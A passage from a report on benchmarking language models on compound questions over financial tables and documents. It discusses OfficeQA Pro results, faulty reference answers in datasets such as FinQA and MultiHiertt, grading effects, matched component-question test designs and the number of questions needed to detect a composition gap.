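| Four models | 37.5 | 52.8 | 15.3 |

The four models are Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Genie works from documents that Databricks' parser has already processed, so its gains can't all be credited to its harness. On OfficeQA Pro, parsing alone added 12.5 points. Genie also cut the cost of running Claude Fable 5 by a factor of about nine. In Claude Code, the model kept trying to parse large numbers of documents, at an average cost of $37.36 per question.

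Databricks had first used the questions in a competition for 11 academic teams, whose agents averaged 41.1%. The winning team answered 57 of the 90 questions correctly (63.3%), and the best Genie setup answered 54 (60%). A gap of three questions is too small to tell which is better. Databricks has published the questions and the parsed documents, so others can check its results.

The same kinds of failure occurred as on the first archive, including misread pages and the use of figures that later reports had revised. Agents also mixed up categories, such as by using a figure for the wrong group of agencies. The new questions draw on an average of 6.7 documents and as many as 24, so small errors have more places to enter. But V2 doesn't test the steps separately, so nobody can tell how much accuracy the models lose beyond what the buildup of these errors explains.

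### Later scores

Scores on these tests are hard to compare without knowing the setup. LLM Stats' *OfficeQA Pro* leaderboard listed GPT-5.5 at 54.1% in June 2026. GPT-5.4 scored 36.1% with PDFs and 56.4% with parsed documents, so GPT-5.5's score could be a large improvement or a slight decline, depending on the setup.

Scores on V2 may have risen since Databricks ran its tests. The newest Anthropic model it tested was Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes that model's successor, Fable 5.1, as an advance in knowledge work.

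## When a drop in accuracy is not a failure to combine skills

If the reference answer to the Alder question is wrong, a model that correctly answers 26% gets no credit. A tester who had also asked the component questions would see the model get all of them right but be marked wrong on the combined question, just as if it had failed to combine its skills. Strict grading and unclear wording can produce the same pattern, as can harder material in the combined question if the component scores come from an easier test.

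### Errors in the reference answers

The team behind *SPARTA* re-examined 100 random questions from each of several table-and-text datasets. It reports errors in 30% of the questions from TAT-QA, 27% from FinQA (another test about company finances), 26% from MultiHiertt and 21% from HybridQA. Its breakdown corresponds to these counts:

| Per 100 questions | One source is enough | Reference answer incomplete | Reference wrong, or no answer possible |
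|---|---|---|---|
| TAT-QA | 29 | 0 | 1 |
| FinQA | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| MultiHiertt | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| HybridQA | 11 | 5 | 5 |

(The FinQA row adds up to 17 because the paper gives two figures, 27% in its main comparison and 17% in its appendix. Only 17 fits the breakdown.)

A model can lose credit for a right answer if the reference answer is incomplete or wrong. A question that one source can answer isn't a compound question, and it usually makes the test easier. One source can answer nearly all the flawed TAT-QA questions, so the dataset's 30% error rate doesn't suggest that TAT-QA scores are too low. MultiHiertt is more worrying because a model could lose credit for a right answer on 22 questions in 100.

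The SPARTA team found no errors in 100 of the benchmark's questions. But three students had already checked and corrected the questions, and the team was comparing its own benchmark with rivals. Even with no errors in 100 questions, the true error rate could still be up to about 3%.

### What the errors do to HybridQA scores

To see how these errors affect a score, take 100 HybridQA questions with the faults in the table. A weaker model can answer 60% of true compound questions and 80% of those that need one source. A stronger one can answer 90% and 95%. In the worst case, neither gets any credit on the 10 questions with faulty references:

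| Questions marked correct | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| 79 sound compound questions | 47.4 | 71.1 |
| 11 questions that need one source | 8.8 | 10.5 |
| 10 questions with faulty references | 0 | 0 |
| Reported score | 56.2 | 81.6 |

The faulty references lower the weaker model's score by 6 points and the stronger model's by 9. The one-source questions raise the scores by 2.2 and 0.6 points. The reported scores are therefore 3.8 and 8.4 points below the models' true accuracy on compound questions, and the stronger model's reported lead is about 25 points instead of 30.

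Faulty references can also create a composition gap. If 10% of the compound questions have faulty references and the component questions have none, a model that answers everything correctly has an all-parts-correct rate of 100% but scores only 90% on the compound questions. The gap is 10 points even though the model never failed to combine steps. One-source questions shrink the measured gap. If combining steps lowers a model's accuracy by 20 points on true compound questions and has no effect on one-source questions, the gap on a test with 11% one-source questions will be only 17.8 points.

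Faulty reference answers in HybridQA would have lowered GPT-5's score there, so they can't explain why it scored 30 points lower on SPARTA. Correcting them would probably widen the gap, though removing the questions that need only one source might narrow it a little.

### Independent checks

Tang, E and colleagues (2025) also found errors in test sets based on FinQA and TAT-QA. In *FinanceReasoning*, they corrected the answer or clarified the question for 113 of the 795 FinQA questions (14.2%) and 28 of the 288 TAT-QA questions (9.7%). The FinQA rate is roughly in line with the SPARTA team's 10 faulty references in 100. The SPARTA team found only one faulty reference in TAT-QA, so it may have missed some, or the questions that Tang and colleagues reviewed may be more error-prone than a random sample.

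After the corrections, DeepSeek-V3's score on the FinQA questions rose from 61.8% to 85.4%. Even if the model had missed all 113 changed questions before and answered them all correctly afterward, they would explain only 14.2 of the 23.6 points gained. The rest probably comes from new grading rules. Tang and colleagues narrowed the permitted error from 1% to 0.2%, which should lower scores, but they also specified the units, signs and decimal places to use. DeepSeek-R1 went from 0.9 points behind V3 to 2 points ahead.

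Two checks of MultiHiertt reached very different results. When Zhao and colleagues evaluated 100 of their own questions, 93.2% got a high rating for correctness, but the SPARTA team found faulty references in 22%. The two teams may have applied different standards, and it is hard to say which is right without a third audit.

Single-skill tests have errors too. Vendrow and colleagues gave questions from older tests to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model missed. They removed 27 of 200 TabFact questions about tables as badly written and corrected the answers to 3 more. They also removed 41 to 86 of the 250 questions in each of three reading tests, including HotpotQA. Such errors lower scores on single-skill tests, so they can hide a real loss of accuracy from combining skills.

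Compound questions probably have more faulty reference answers, because annotators can make a mistake at each step. If an annotator gets each step right 98% of the time, independently, then 98% of one-step reference answers are right, but only about 90% of five-step ones. A perfect model would then score about 8 points lower on the five-step questions.

Annotators often need correcting. In *FinMMDocR* (2025), a test with multi-step questions about financial documents, 494 of the 600 draft questions that passed a first screening needed revision. Most revisions concerned the location of the evidence, but 80 questions had faulty solution code, such as a wrong formula. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that annotators easily confuse a segment's figures with the whole company's, and that a keyword search can find half of a table without its header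 or footnote. Any of these mistakes could produce a wrong reference answer for the Alder question.

Unless test takers often make the same mistakes as the annotator, a high score by people or models means that few of a test's reference answers are wrong, because a right answer can't match a wrong reference. In AgentCoMa, people got 82.8% of the compound questions right, so faulty references could account for at most about 17 points of a model's composition gap. That would just cover Llama 3.3 70B's gap of 16.7 points, but only half of Qwen3 32B's gap of 35. The true share is probably much smaller, because a second expert checked every question.

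### Strict grading and unclear questions

A model can also lose credit for an answer that means the same as the reference answer. In *SciTaRC*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested models on 371 questions about tables in scientific papers. GPT-5 and Grok 4.1 Fast both scored 76.8% when another model judged whether their answers were right, but by exact match GPT-5 scored 22.1% and Grok 4.1 Fast only 2.7%. The judge's scores are the better measure here, since the judge agreed with people on more than 95% of the answers they checked.

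The low exact-match scores come from the form of the answers. One reference answer in SciTaRC names a language and then two models with a different language for each, and a correct response could phrase this in many ways. Component questions usually have short answers, such as "North" or "5,040", that leave less room for variation. A tester who uses exact match for both kinds of question may therefore find a composition gap that comes only from the wording of the longer answers.

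Yu and colleagues reviewed 251 apparent composition failures on their questions about dates and found that in 70 of them (28%) the model's reasoning was largely correct, but its final answer was malformed or the scoring was wrong. A grading review of OracleLadder, Wang and colleagues' test with roadmaps for math problems, flagged a similar share, 22% to 29%. In both cases, grading faults explain only about a quarter of the apparent failures.

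Some questions have more than one defensible answer. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a question asks for "the range of" some values, and a model could answer 70.18–81.05 or give the difference, 10.87. "What was North's revenue in 2023?" has the same problem, because Alder restated the figure.

Rewording a question can introduce a new ambiguity. In *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, Zhang (2026) corrected 106 of the 1,082 questions in a test about long PDFs. One asked for a company's "total debt" without saying whether leases count. Zhang changed it to "all debt plus all lease liabilities", but then found $41 million of short-term borrowings that the filing disclosed only in a note. The final version lists which balance sheet lines to add.

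Another correction concerns the percentage change in Amazon's allowance for returned goods, which fell from 156 to 62. The reference answer was 60.3%, without the minus sign. Such an error lowers a system's score only when the system answers correctly, so it tends to affect strong systems more. Zhang found the errors by checking one system's confident answers that had been marked wrong, so the 106 corrections don't show how common errors are in the test as a whole.

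### Harder questions

*Same Content, Different Representations* (2025) compares table lookups with questions that combine several operations. GPT-4o answered 72.6% of the lookups correctly and 36.2% of the combined questions. The combined questions are not built from the lookups, so they may involve harder operations. Errors accumulating across steps could also explain the whole drop. If a combined question took three steps, each as hard as a lookup, the product baseline would be 38% (0.726³).

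A tester can control for difficulty by keeping the problem the same and changing only its form. *TabularMath* (2025) turns math word problems into questions about tables. Since the arithmetic is the same, a lower score on the table version than on the original would show how much accuracy the model loses when it has to read a table. To measure the loss from combining table reading with other steps, the tester also needs component questions, which test each step separately.

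### A matched test on charts

I know of no table benchmark from 2025 or 2026 that asks a model a compound question and all its component questions about the same table. The closest is *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (2026), which uses 1,077 questions about charts. Each question has three versions, in which the model extracts the data from the chart, solves the question using correct data it is given, or answers directly from the chart.

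When a model got both parts of a question right, it still failed the direct version 20.5% to 38.2% of the time, depending on the model. This conditional failure rate is different from the composition gap, which has to be calculated from other figures. The Qwen model got both parts right on 770 questions (71.5%) but failed the direct version of 158 of them. Those 158 failures seem to make up 40.2% of its errors, which would mean 393 errors in total and a direct accuracy of 63.5%. Subtracting that from 71.5% would give a composition gap of 8 points. The same calculation would give InternVL a gap of about 21 points.

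These results are the closest evidence that models lose accuracy when they have to read values and calculate in one answer. But reading values off a chart is different from finding a cell in a table, and the test doesn't involve footnotes, a second document or search.

### A matched test for the Birch and Alder question

For the Alder question, a tester could ask: "By what percentage did revenue grow from 2023 to 2024 in the segment that Birch bought? Use restated figures where the documents give them, and round to one decimal place." The second sentence removes the ambiguity about the 2023 figure and fixes the form of the answer, which is 26.0%. There would be four component questions, with the same instructions:

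1. Which segment did Birch buy? (North)
2. What was North's revenue in 2023? (4,000)
3. What was North's revenue in 2024? (5,040)
4. Revenue was 4,000 in 2023 and 5,040 in 2024. By what percentage did it grow? (26.0%)

The model gets each question in a fresh conversation, so that one answer can't help with another. Both documents stay in every prompt, because otherwise the compound question would come with more distracting text than its parts. The table also has to keep the same format and row order. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, found that GPT-5 Mini spotted all the rows with relevant errors in 60.6% of cases when those rows were near the bottom of a table, but in 43.9% when they were near the top.

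The tester then repeats the compound question with more and more help. An and colleagues did something similar in STaD by revealing the solved steps one at a time. Here, the model first has to search a folder of reports. Next it gets the right pages as scans, then a clean text version of the table, then the two correct cells (4,000 and 5,040), and finally the formula, (later − earlier) / earlier. The point at which it starts to answer correctly suggests what went wrong:

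| No help | Right pages | Clean table | Correct cells | Formula | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Right | The search missed a page |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Parsing damaged the table |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | The model picked the wrong segment or misread the table, or it failed to combine the steps |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | The model chose the wrong formula |
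| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The model calculated wrongly, or the reference or scoring is faulty |

The component questions separate the explanations in the third row. If the model answers 4,200 to question 2, it has missed the footnote even when it had nothing else to do. If it answers all four component questions correctly but still fails the compound question with the clean table, it has probably failed to combine the steps. The component questions can also help with the last row. If a model answers question 4 correctly but fails when given both the cells and the formula, the tester should first check the reference answer and the scoring, because the two tasks are almost the same. The tester should repeat each question several times to rule out luck.

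Zhang and colleagues gave three models 154 questions about tables with errors such as missing or implausible values. Marking the errors made little clear difference. But when the models could run code, they scored 39.0 to 59.1 points higher with repaired tables than with marked ones. A tester who hadn't tried the repaired tables might blame much of this loss on a failure to combine steps.

However, repairing the tables also removed decisions that the models would otherwise have had to make, such as whether to correct a value or drop its row. The clean table in the Alder test should therefore still show 4,200 with its footnote, because printing 4,000 in the cell would do part of the table interpretation for the model.

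SciTaRC tested something like the last kind of help by giving four models a correct step-by-step plan for each question. Accuracy rose by 6.2, 4.3 and 0.6 points for three of them and fell by 0.2 points for the fourth, so not knowing which steps to take was not their main problem. SciTaRC concludes that the models struggle to carry out long chains of steps, but it has no component questions, so the cause could also be misread cells or wrong arithmetic within single steps.

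### How many questions the test needs

The comparison should be paired, with the same model answering each compound question and its component questions. Pairing keeps the tables equally hard and requires fewer questions.

For each compound question, the tester records whether the model got all the parts right and whether it got the whole right. Only the pairs in which these two results differ affect the composition gap. Suppose they differ in 15% of pairs. In 12.5% the parts are right and the whole is wrong, and in 2.5% it is the other way around, so the gap is 10 points. If d is the share of pairs that differ and g is the gap, the number of questions needed is roughly:

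n = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²)]² / g²

The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no gap. The value 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real (80% power). With d = 0.15 and g = 0.10:

n = [0.759 + 0.314]² / 0.01 ≈ 115

If the two sets of questions were unrelated and the accuracies were 75% and 65%, the tester would need about 330 questions in each set to detect the gap. Detecting a smaller gap also takes more questions, about 470 pairs for a gap of 5 points when 15% of pairs differ. LIT-RAGBench has 54 main questions, so it would be too small to detect either gap even if it had component questions.

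The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. If ten of them use the same table, one misread heading can make all ten answers wrong, so 115 questions about a dozen tables give much less information than 115 questions that each use a different table.

A larger test doesn't remove the error caused by faulty reference answers. If 10% of the compound questions had faulty reference answers, a perfect model would show a gap of about 10 points. With 115 questions, that false gap would usually be statistically significant.

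### What to publish besides an average

Readers can't calculate a composition gap from an average score on compound questions. For each model, a benchmark report should give the number of questions where the model got both the parts and the whole right, only the parts right, only the whole right, and neither right. Publishing the individual answers would be better still, because others could then regrade them or drop questions that turn out to be flawed.

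The report should also describe how the answers were graded, give scores under both a strict and a lenient rule, and count refusals separately. It should describe the harness and the form in which the model received the documents. On OfficeQA Pro, which counts only exact answers, parsing the archive raised GPT-5.4's score by 20 points.

Finally, readers need to know how many references are wrong and how much the errors change the scores. *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (2026), a test of finding evidence in financial documents, reports both. Two financial experts independently reviewed a 10% sample from each task. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement was already high, at 0.74 to 0.88 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They corrected 1.3% of the numbers in one task and 2.1% of the facts in another. Using the corrected references changed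 model scores by at most 1.4 points on the reviewed questions, so faulty references would be unlikely to explain a 10-point gap on such a test.
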